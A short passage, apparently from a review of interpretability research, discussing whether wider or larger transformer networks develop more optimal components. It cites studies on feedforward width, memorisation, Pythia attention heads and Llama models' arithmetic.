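If limited capacity keeps components from being optimal, larger networks should do better. Wurgaft and colleagues found some support for this when they widened the feedforward layers of their transformers. The fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width, and the wider networks memorised more. They therefore came closer to the best strategy for the training tasks and moved further from the one that works on new tasks.

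These were small networks, and the researchers compared complete strategies rather than components. The evidence from language models is mixed. The heads in Rivière and Trott's larger Pythia model handled word meanings more reliably, but Llama3-70B was worse at division than a model about a ninth of its size. Todd and colleagues studied only one size of Llama, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would improve line breaks less in a larger version.
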